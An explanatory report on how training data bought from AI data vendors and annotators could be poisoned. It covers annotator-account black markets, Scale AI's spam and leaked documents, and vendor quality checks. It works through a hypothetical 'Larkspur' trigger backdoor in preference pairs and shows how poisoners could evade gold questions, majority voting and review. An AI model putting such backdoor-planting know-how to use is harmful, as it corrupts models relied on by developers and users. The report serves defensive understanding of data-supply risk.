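# Poisoned data from AI data vendors, licensing partners and annotation contractors

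## How AI developers buy training data, and what poisoning it means

Companies that build large language models train them on enormous amounts of text, much of which they collect from the public web or buy. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Buying data gives attackers an opportunity to do this, because people the developer doesn't know write the data and other firms store it until delivery.

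The largest buyers are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They buy mainly from data vendors, firms that recruit people to write, rank or check text and sell the results. Vendors call these people experts, raters or contributors, and "annotator" covers all of them. Some are lawyers, doctors and PhD holders, whose work The Information describes in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Others do low-paid piecework, which in Brazil pays an average of under $2 an hour, according to Dias (2026) in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*.

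### What developers buy, and where it goes

Developers usually use licensed text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of writing. They pay the owners of forums, archives and news sites for the right to include their text. Recently, developers have also started buying private documents. The Paris startup OOAK sells AI labs real company records for training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software. Its revenue has passed an annual rate of $100 million, according to *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026). Developers can also use such records in later stages of training.

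A pretrained model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. To improve it, developers buy demonstrations, in which an annotator reads a question and writes the answer a good assistant would give. Developers then train the model further to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Judging an answer is quicker than writing one, so developers also buy preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers use the pairs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are predicted to prefer. In the older method, the developer first trains a separate reward model, which learns from the pairs to score answers. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization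 (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Poisoned pairs therefore act directly on the language model under DPO, whereas under PPO they must first corrupt the reward model, and the effect must then carry over to the language model.

Checkable tasks are the newest of the four goods. A task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with a set of tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts the task, and a program checks the answer and assigns the reward. People write the tasks and the checkers, but they don't judge the individual answers. Some of these tasks now take place in simulated workplaces. Foody (2026), co-founder of the data vendor Mercor, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune, a startup Mercor bought in July 2026, spent two years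 recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on.

Developers can also use AI feedback, in which a model replaces some of the annotators by writing the preference labels or critiques.

### One preference pair, from order to training run

Suppose a developer wants its model to give better advice on software security and orders 10,000 preference pairs. One prompt asks how to store users' passwords. Answer A recommends keeping only a salted hash, a scrambled form from which a thief cannot easily recover the password. Answer B recommends saving the passwords as plain text. An honest annotator marks A as better. Contracts differ, but a pair typically passes through the following parties.

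The developer's staff write the guidelines and use a model to generate the two answers. Only they can read or change the order until they send it. At the vendor, project managers see the whole job and turn the guidelines into instructions for workers. The vendor often leaves out the buyer's name at this stage, and Dias found that projects go out under nicknames or a line of description. Workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start.

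The pair is then stored on a platform, the web application where annotators work, which may belong to the vendor, a subcontractor or the developer. The platform's administrators can read every item and, if their permissions allow, rewrite any of them. Anyone who steals an administrator's password can do the same. Subcontracting gives more people access. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. It describes "complex webs of contractors" between those workers and the technology companies.

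Next the annotator reads the pair and picks an answer. Some projects provide a fixed prompt. Others have the annotator write it too, which gives a dishonest annotator far more opportunity to poison the data. Annotators may also use tools that nobody asked for. Dias found that many Brazilian workers classifying posts for Meta through the vendor Appen, who had about 90 seconds per post, used ChatGPT to help.

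A reviewer may then approve, correct or reject the label, or the platform may give the same pair to several annotators and keep the majority answer. Review works better when reviewers know the subject and have enough time. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A survey by a union may over-represent unhappy workers, but even if the true figure were much lower, a wrong label on a specialised question would often look like an honest mistake.

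Finally, the vendor exports the finished pairs and the developer's engineers download them. After that, nobody at the vendor can alter the developer's copy. The engineers remove duplicates, filter the pairs, and mix them with data from elsewhere before training begins.

### What a poisoned pair does

A hostile annotator's crudest attack is to mark answer B. One flipped label among 10,000 has almost no effect. Hundreds might make the model worse at security in general, but the developer's ordinary tests would probably catch that.

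A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. In the password example, the attacker adds "for the Larkspur project" to the prompt and marks B, the insecure answer, as better. The attacker does the same with other prompts and labels everything else honestly. A model trained on the whole set may learn to give sound advice in general but bad advice whenever Larkspur comes up, and tests that never mention Larkspur would miss the problem.

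An attacker can poison the other kinds of purchased data in the same way. An annotator who writes demonstrations can write the insecure answer. An attacker who supplies checkable tasks can plant the fault in the checker, so that it rewards a bad solution when the trigger is present. An attacker can also publish forum posts that pair the trigger phrase with the bad advice.

Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 200 test prompts mention Larkspur and the model recommends something insecure on 150 of them, the rate is 75%. Researchers need to compare this with the rate on the same prompts without the trigger, because if the model recommends something insecure on 70% of those, the trigger makes little difference.

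Poisoned data can be measured by the number of poisoned examples or by the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. For instance, 100 poisoned examples are 1% of a set of 10,000 but 0.01% of a set of a million. If an attack's success depends on the rate, a developer can dilute the poison by buying more clean data. But if it depends on the number of poisoned examples, a larger data set gives no protection, and one malicious annotator who labels many examples is as dangerous to a large developer as to a small one.

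### The vendors in 2026

Mercor has become the most prominent vendor. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and Foody says its network has more than five million experts. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that most of its work so far has been for frontier labs and that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue multiplies a recent month by twelve, so it overstates what a growing firm earned over the past year. Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information.

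Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子. Two-thirds of $614 million, divided among the five million people in its network, comes to about $82 each for six months. Most of them cannot have been doing much paid work, and the number who handle training data in a given week must be far smaller than five million.

Surge AI is older and less public. Contrary Research says it has more than a million labellers and experts. *Surge AI*, an investment-research profile by Sacra, estimates the company's 2024 annualised revenue at $1.2 billion, with about a dozen frontier labs driving the growth. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has grown fastest. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its annualised revenue from AI training, before it pays its contractors, rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. A firm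 growing that fast has to vet new workers at a similar pace. Turing, which started by matching software engineers with remote jobs, sells coding and other expert data to similar buyers.

Scale AI was the best-known vendor until 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Scale had sales of $870 million in 2024 and that a $14.3 billion deal with Meta valued it at almost $29 billion. Within days of the deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs.

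A handful of vendors serve most of the leading developers at once. According to 茄子 and Sacra, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all customers of both Mercor and Surge. An intruder in either vendor's systems might therefore reach all three developers. Mercor's corporate customers are exposed too because, according to Foody, they use the same experts and training infrastructure as the AI labs.

Developers spread cheaper data work across more vendors. Dias reports that SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counted at least 30 data-work platforms serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18 of them. Using many vendors limits what an attacker gains from any one, but it means Amazon has 18 sets of workers and systems to check.

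Vendors also shut down. Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large centre in Nairobi, used to work for Meta and OpenAI. In April 2026 it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 Nairobi workers after Meta ended a contract, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. By November it was winding down and selling its assets. It blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors, which Perrigo (2026) disclosed in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that once had more than 500,000 registered workers, was due to close on 30 September, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), one of those workers.

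Turnover can make a backdoor harder to trace. A backdoor may be discovered years after the purchase, and to trace it the developer needs to know who labelled which item and what else that person worked on. Often only the vendor has this information. Once the vendor is in liquidation, its logs may pass to a buyer or be lost, and the staff who understood them have left. The developer would lose that trail even if every Sama worker was honest.

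### Three kinds of access

An attacker can place a worker with a vendor or recruit one who is already there, without a break-in. The worker controls their own labels and demonstrations, the tasks they write, and their own prompts where the project asks for them. They don't control their colleagues' answers, which items they receive, the reviewer's decision, or how the developer filters and mixes the data. Because of the nicknames and secrecy agreements, the worker may not even know whose model the data will train. This makes it harder to target one company, but it is only a small obstacle for an attacker who would accept any of them.

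Majority voting makes it much harder for a lone worker to poison labels. Suppose a share *q* of annotators is hostile, the platform assigns three annotators at random to each pair, and the vendor keeps the majority label. The attackers decide a pair's label only if at least two of its three annotators are hostile, which happens with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. For *q* = 1% that is about 0.03%, so voting cuts the poisoning rate more than thirtyfold. But the vendor pays for three judgements instead of one, and voting doesn't protect demonstrations, because each has a single writer.

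An attacker who compromises a vendor's systems can affect much more data. The attacker might be an outside intruder or an employee with administrator rights. Read access exposes guidelines, client names and review rules, which would help someone write poisoned data that passes inspection. Write access lets the attacker change thousands of items produced by many different workers, even after review, when possibly no one will look at them again before delivery. Because an attacker may have only read access, a data theft does not prove that any data was poisoned, but it can still lose the vendor business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its work with Meta because of a breach. Even an intruder with full control of a vendor's systems cannot change batches the developer has already downloaded, data from other vendors, or the developer's own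 tests. One vendor may supply only a small part of a developer's data, as Scale did for OpenAI.

Writing on a licensed platform takes the least effort. The developer pays the platform's owner, but the public writes the text, and contributors often need only an account. They control their own posts and, on a wiki, can also edit other people's. They cannot write preference labels, demonstrations or checkers, and they cannot choose when the developer copies the site or what its filters discard. Moderators may delete the poison before the developer copies the site. Any poison that remains is a tiny part of a pretraining set, and fine-tuning may later remove the behaviour it causes. However, one post can reach every developer that licenses the site. Company records of the kind OOAK sells could also let outsiders add text to training data if the records include incoming e-mail or support tickets.

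## The black market in verified annotator accounts

An attacker who wants a worker inside a data vendor can apply for the job or try to buy or rent an existing annotator account. People on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram offer accounts that they say have already passed a vendor's identity checks. Most of the evidence concerns Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance annotators. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. The group names Meta, Google and Anthropic among Scale's customers.

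### What two undercover reporters found

Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers entered this market under false names for *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They probably did so before Meta's deal with Scale in June 2025, since they give Scale's value as $13.8 billion, less than half its valuation in that deal.

Reporters posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. Its organiser, who had a Kenyan phone number, advertised verified Outlier accounts in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Another man with a Kenyan number, Felix, asked Bartolome to lend his identity for a new Spanish account, which Felix would use or possibly sell. Felix started the registration. A confirmation message reached the reporters' phone, and Outlier then asked for Bartolome's photo ID. The reporters broke off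 contact at that point, so they did not learn whether Outlier would have approved the account. Felix also said he got ten false accounts a day, but there is no other evidence for that figure.

Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid the $70, then another $30 for an extra they supposedly needed. When Rehan asked for $50 more, they refused, and they never received the account. This is good evidence that sellers cheat buyers, but it doesn't show that Rehan had an account to sell. The price was also suspicious, because an account that really paid $35 an hour would earn back $70 in two hours. Its owner would have little reason to sell it at that price unless they expected Outlier to close it soon.

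The reporters also posed as a Romanian named Tudor and advertised for "taskers", people who do the work on somebody else's account, offering them 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya replied, and all said they could work on accounts registered abroad. One of them, Victor, showed Tudor a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and said its owner paid him half. Jonathan sent images from an Italian account, with dates and project names. Mugo offered a team, but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

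The test ended with these conversations. Jonathan's images are the best evidence that people work on rented accounts, although someone looking for work could fake a screenshot. Mugo's complaint is fairly believable because it made him a less attractive partner. He also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, another Scale platform. The reporters thought this unlikely because Remotasks had left Kenya in March 2024.

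AlgorithmWatch offers thin evidence for its introductory warning that criminal networks are taking over the management of work accounts. The reporters met one swindler, and another member of the WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud. Later in the article, they say only that account managers and taskers "may belong to or be attached to criminal networks", which is closer to what they found.

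Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to the extracts in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it. Meta has two reasons to care about the trade, since it owns Facebook and also holds 49% of Scale AI, according to the Reuters reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026).

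The number of groups is not a reliable measure of the number of working accounts, because one seller can post in dozens of groups and some sellers, perhaps including Rehan, have no account to sell. Scale's internal documents are better evidence that the problem is real. Business Insider learned from them that the company had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had barred users in some countries from projects to curb cheating.

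### Why people buy and rent accounts

Outlier recruits worldwide and pays customary local rates, according to AlgorithmWatch. Most data labellers live in low-wage countries, AFP reported, citing research by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, while those in America and Europe usually earn much more.

Rehan's figure of $35 an hour gives an idea of the incentive. On Tudor's terms, the tasker would receive $14 of it, at least seven times the average that Dias reports for data piecework in Brazil, and the account's owner would keep $21 for lending a name. Rehan had good reason to exaggerate, but even at $10 an hour the tasker would receive $4, double the Brazilian average. Asking prices also varied by country. A man in India offered Tudor access to an Indian account for $25, about a third of what Rehan wanted for a European one, and the reporters found little interest in Indian accounts.

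People also share accounts for innocent reasons. Family members may take turns on one account, and some food couriers lend theirs to undocumented migrants, sometimes without a fee. Outlier's bonuses may also encourage sharing. Bot Mutiny relates that Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the Paris research collective DiPLab, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A person who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task. Unless the tasks are very short, several people working in shifts on one account would earn the bonus much more easily.

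### What a traded account would give an attacker

The person doing the work may not be the person the vendor verified. For the vendor, this is primarily a quality problem, since judgement it sells as a Canadian chemist's may come from someone whose knowledge of chemistry nobody has tested. It also weakens three other protections against poisoning.

Vendors can exclude people in certain countries from sensitive projects, as Scale has done. A rented account gets around this restriction because the vendor applies it to the account's registered owner.

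Majority voting also becomes weaker, because it relies on three accounts belonging to three people. Suppose 1,000 accounts work on a project and the platform picks three at random for each preference pair. An attacker with one account can never cast two of the three votes, but an attacker with 40, the number Mugo said he had lost, would cast at least two on about 0.46% of the pairs, or 46 in an order of 10,000. The attacker couldn't choose which 46, and if the project fixes the prompts, few of them might suit a backdoor. A vendor could also notice that the same 40 accounts kept agreeing on strange answers.

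The third protection is being able to trace a backdoor through the vendor's records. If the account was rented, those records lead only to its registered owner. That might be someone like Bartolome, who lent out an identity and never saw the data. The vendor would then have to find the tasker through a chain of phone numbers and pseudonyms.

The main advantages of buying traded accounts over registering honestly or bribing an annotator are anonymity and access to many accounts. Buyers run a high risk of paying and getting nothing, which is what happened to the reporters.

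### Identity checks and the complaints against them

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, that Outlier also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

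Verification at sign-up cannot rule out account rental, because the account's owner may be a real person with genuine documents who lets someone else take over later. Checks during the work are more useful. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that Outlier asks workers for selfies and ID images periodically as well as at sign-up. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026), which examined the platform's published policies, reports that Outlier also captures the worker's screen about once a minute on some projects. Under those policies, an automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

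Outlier seems to have closed many accounts. An American student in Germany who works for the platform told AlgorithmWatch that it had "started banning significantly more people", and Mugo's complaint is consistent with this. Outlier gave no number, and it is unclear how many of the banned workers were impostors. A stricter system will catch more rented accounts, but it will also cut off more honest people who have already done the work.

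On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to Rijo (2026) in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, noyb alleges that Scale tracks workers with advertising and analytics tools, puts them through repeated biometric checks, and ignores their requests for their own data. For the biometric checks, workers must send ID documents and video of their faces to Persona, an identity-verification firm. According to Bot Mutiny, noyb calls these checks invasive in the complaints and argues that Scale repeats them without explanation and breaks EU rules on biometric data.

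These privacy objections would stand even if the checks caught every impostor. They leave Scale with an awkward choice, because periodic face checks are one of the few direct ways to tell whether the registered owner is still the one working. If Scale checked faces less often, an impostor could work unnoticed for longer.

In a statement to Reuters, reported by EconoTimes, Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said its practices are disclosed and require consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. But Popular AI points out that in its notice on screen monitoring, Scale relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, which requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people it monitors. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but they lose paid sessions on projects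 that require it.

The trade in accounts gives Scale a concrete reason to check who is working, but it is a much weaker justification for the trackers associated with TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. If noyb is right that those companies receive details of the pages workers visit, the trackers might expose information about the confidential projects that Scale says it is protecting.

No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Rijo explains that no single lead authority will handle them because Scale has no main establishment in the EU. The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions. A ruling against repeated face checks would matter to buyers of training data because it would weaken the protection of European accounts, which are among the most sought after on the black market.

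Scale also keeps some of its evidence only briefly. It says it deletes ordinary screen captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and that it may keep screen video for 90 days, with some exceptions. Popular AI reports that Scale can keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the platform. A developer who found a backdoor a year after delivery might therefore still learn whose documents were used to open an account, but would probably be too late to see who had been using it.

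### North Korea's remote IT workers

The people Bird and Schepers met wanted money, and nothing suggests that a government had sent them. North Korea's remote IT workers are the best evidence that a state can place large numbers of contractors under false identities. Fortune reports that thousands of North Koreans have used false identities to get remote technology jobs in the United States and other wealthy countries, and that their government confiscates most of their pay.

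Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* reports that, according to nine security officials, every Fortune 500 company they had encountered had accidentally hired a North Korean IT worker. The security firm CrowdStrike has investigated more than 320 cases in which North Koreans got jobs as remote software developers. Security firms have an interest in making the threat look large, but prosecutors have also brought cases. *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 14 people for helping such workers get jobs, along with two arrests and the seizure of 187 devices.

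Estimates of North Korean IT workers' earnings differ widely. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts them at $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024. Fortune gives an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years. Even the lower CSIS figure would total $1.75 billion over five years, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile unless earnings rose steeply. By either estimate, the programme earns enough to support many people whose only job is to obtain and maintain false identities.

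The division of labour resembles the one between account owners and taskers. Axios reports that in some groups, people with good English attend the interviews and hand the job to a developer once they get it. McKenzie (2026), an independent researcher who gained an invitation to a cell's online workspaces, describes one such recruit, called Jasmine, in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. Within days the cell gave her a false persona, a quota of accounts to build over two to three weeks, and a meeting with a client's chief executive. Other operatives did the technical work.

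Annotation work should be easier to get than a software job, since many software employers hold interviews and set coding exercises, whereas Outlier relies on a largely automated sign-up. But a skilled programmer can usually earn more from a salaried job than from piecework, which may be why the jobs Axios and CSIS describe are mostly in software and technical support. Neither reports a North Korean in an annotation job. The low pay would hardly matter to a state that took the work to poison a model rather than to raise money.

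Besides collecting a salary, some North Korean workers have stolen data and extorted their employers, and CSIS says that some groups install backdoors, here meaning hidden ways back into a company's computers. A state that already had people earning money in annotation jobs could likewise put them to other uses later.

### Whether annotators have sabotaged training data

AlgorithmWatch, Axios and CSIS report no case of an annotator deliberately corrupting data to change a model. The taskers in the Outlier investigation had good reason to avoid it. Victor told Tudor that people lose their accounts by submitting poor work, and that he had kept his because his work was good.

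This is only weak evidence that sabotage hasn't happened. Axios found that companies that hire North Koreans by mistake often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of legal trouble. A vendor that discovered poisoned labels would have similar reasons for silence. A competent saboteur would also submit good work, as Victor does, and corrupt only the examples that contain the trigger. Careless and worthless work, such as the spam that Scale AI paid for on its projects for Google, is much easier to document.

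## Scale AI's work for Google: paid spam and publicly accessible documents

In 2023 and 2024, Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI models. "Bulba" was a code name for Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in the relevant fields, and the work often called for an advanced degree.

Sam Blum of the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the programme and published an account of them in June 2025. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, which summarises Blum's findings, says that contractors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents describe the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Fluent false information is much harder to spot than gibberish, and machine-written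 reasoning is useless to a customer who is paying for an expert's own thinking.

The contractors came through Scale's platforms Remotasks and Outlier. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contractors' work, told Inc. that nobody checked whether workers had the degrees clients required. The manager also said that Scale's Allocations team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor from the Inc. article, who said there was "no authentication at the beginning".

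Scale's staff noticed the problem, but their remedies were crude. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. Staff were told in memos to reject or remove contractors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This shut out honest experts there, while some of the spammers Scale caught came back using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Blocking known VPN addresses doesn't solve this either. The man who tried to borrow an identity from AlgorithmWatch's reporters used a residential proxy, which made his traffic appear to come from a home in Spain.

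In many cases Scale paid for the spam, because its reviewers couldn't catch everyone. "People made so much money," the former contributor said. Landymore gives no total, so we don't know what share of the programme's budget went to worthless work.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This doesn't contradict the claim about payment, since a vendor can pay for an item and discard it later. The two sides disagree about how much spam reached Google, but the former contractors could see only what workers submitted. TechCrunch's sources in *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* (2025) said that researchers at Meta regarded Scale's data as low quality. If the researchers were right, some poor work probably reached a customer,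 though a different one and at a later date.

### The public Google Docs

Scale also left many of its working documents open to anyone with the link. In June 2025, Business Insider reviewed 85 of these Google Docs, which ran to thousands of pages. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that they included at least seven confidential manuals for Google. The manuals described Bard's weaknesses, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Other files held labelled audio clips for training Meta's chatbots to speak, and 700 prompts from an xAI project called Xylophone.

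Outsiders could edit some of these documents as well as read them. Ticong doesn't say how many, or report that any outsider changed one. The clearest statement that outsiders could make edits comes from contractors, who were talking about the files that listed workers.

Editing an instruction manual could make honest annotators produce bad labels, though it wouldn't change finished labels, which annotators submit through the platform. If an intruder added a rule to prefer answers that recommend a particular company's software, every annotator who followed it would choose the same answer, and majority voting would confirm the poisoned label. Tampering with the manual would work better for introducing a broad bias than for planting a backdoor, because hundreds of people might read it, and some would soon question a rule about an obscure trigger such as "Larkspur".

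An outsider who edited a list of prompts could insert a trigger, but someone else would still write or choose the answers. Editing a list of workers could let the outsider restore a banned account or get an honest worker removed.

Even read access would help an attacker. Spreadsheets listed thousands of contractors' personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Others named people Scale had "mistakenly banned". An attacker could use these lists to choose whom to bribe or whose password to steal.

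Scale said it was investigating and had stopped all users from publicly sharing documents from the systems it managed. This should prevent new leaks of the same kind, but Scale can't retrieve copies that outsiders have already made. Google Docs keeps a history of edits, so Scale could in principle check whether anyone had tampered with the files.

### How vendors check quality

Vendors have several methods for finding bad work, and the Bulba documents show what happens when vendors apply them poorly. These methods all depend on bad work being frequent or obvious. Someone planting a backdoor can do good work on nearly every item, so even a well-run vendor may miss the attacker.

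Before the job starts, the vendor can give workers a qualification test on the subject or the guidelines and admit those who pass. Such a test would have kept out many of the Bulba spammers, but it measures only ability, so a hostile chemist could pass a chemistry test as easily as an honest one. Some marketplaces also let customers select workers by the share of their past work that customers approved, but a patient attacker can earn a high approval rate by working honestly for a few weeks.

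Gold questions are items that the vendor mixes in with the real work and already knows the correct answers to. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 preference pairs, 50 of which are gold questions, and the vendor removes anyone who gets more than five of the 50 wrong. A spammer who picks answers at random has about two chances in a billion of avoiding removal. A poisoner who flips ten of the 1,000 labels and gets the rest right will miss 0.5 gold questions on average, and has less than one chance in 100,000 of missing more than five. If annotators write their own prompts, the poisoner is even harder to catch, because the vendor has no stored answers to new prompts.

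Among the usual checks on preference labels, majority voting is the hardest for a lone poisoner to beat. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite research from 2008 in which non-experts' combined judgements matched the quality of expert labels on language tasks. But combining labels works only if the annotators judge independently.

Finally, reviewers read some or all of the work. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of the 1,000 pairs, the sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten flipped labels. On average it will include one, and one error in about 100 pairs looks like a slip. The reviewer would correct that label and leave the other nine in place. Reviewers may also be contractors themselves, as on OpenAI projects described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). A poisoner with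 an excellent record might become a reviewer, and could then approve their own side's work or alter other people's.

### Machine-written text submitted as human work

The Bulba spammers were early users of a shortcut that soon became common. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 for each summary of a medical paper's abstract. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish between human summaries, taken from an earlier study, and summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It labelled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Keystroke records gave this estimate some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But the sample was tiny, and summarising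 is easy for chatbots.

The researchers built their own classifier because ready-made ones performed badly. When they tested GPTZero, a popular detector, on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, it recognised only six. This result is a reason to doubt the similar tool that Scale's supervisors used at about the same time.

More recent results vary widely between marketplaces. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a marketplace popular with academics. They recorded when participants copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked them at the end whether they had used AI. Based on these signs, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98%, so selecting workers by their record had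 not kept chatbot users out.

Neither figure applies directly to a data vendor. Each group had only about 50 people, and a survey is different from expert annotation. Xu and Malkin also had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot, and some careless participants may have said they used AI without reading the question. The results are more useful as a test of common checks. Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-written answers gave unusual speed as a sign. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they saw fewer signs of chatbot use, but 29.4% of the responses were poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

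Vendors are still dealing with the problem. Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very quick work. An internal document forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said that it bans using language models to complete projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but the number who used AI without being caught is unknown.

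Most of these people want to save effort, and a chatbot's answer may be good. But their shortcuts weaken majority voting, because three annotators who ask the same chatbot will often make the same mistake. Xu and Malkin found that the suspected machine-written answers resembled one another more than the rest did. They also found that 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, possibly because some were working together, which would weaken a vote in the same way.

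### From spam to poison

The Bulba documents partly support the argument that Scale, having paid for gibberish, would also have delivered a backdoor to Google. With so little vetting, an attacker could easily have joined the programme and could have returned after a ban. A review team dealing with 800 spammers also has less time to examine answers that look plausible. However, Outlier now checks identity documents and requires periodic selfies from contributors.

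The rest of the argument is weaker. Scale may have removed the spam after paying for it, and Google may have discarded more before training. Unrelated nonsense from hundreds of people may make a model worse if it reaches training, but it is unlikely to teach the model a particular response to a particular trigger. To do that, a poisoner has to get enough consistent examples through, and the Bulba episode provides no evidence about how many that would take.

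Removing spam does not protect a dataset against poisoning. Even if Osborne is right and Scale removed every piece of spam before delivery, a careful poisoner's work would have stayed in, because it would have looked like some of the best work in the batch. The dispute between Scale and Inc. therefore matters a great deal for judging the quality of what Google bought, but much less for judging whether an attacker could have planted a backdoor in it.

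One of Cox's interviewees falls somewhere between a spammer and a poisoner. This contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, felt guilty about the job and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating prompts. Although this is a single anonymous account, it is direct testimony that an annotator has tried to damage a model on purpose, which the people renting Outlier accounts had no reason to do. The method was also about the easiest kind to detect, because someone who always picks the worst answer will fail nearly every gold question. Someone who does so on only one pair in a hundred will pass almost all of them.

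## The 2026 breach of the data vendor Mercor

At the end of March 2026, hackers breached Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An intruder in a vendor's systems may be able to rewrite the work of thousands of people, even after reviewers have approved it, whereas the annotators in the Outlier and Bulba cases could corrupt only their own work.

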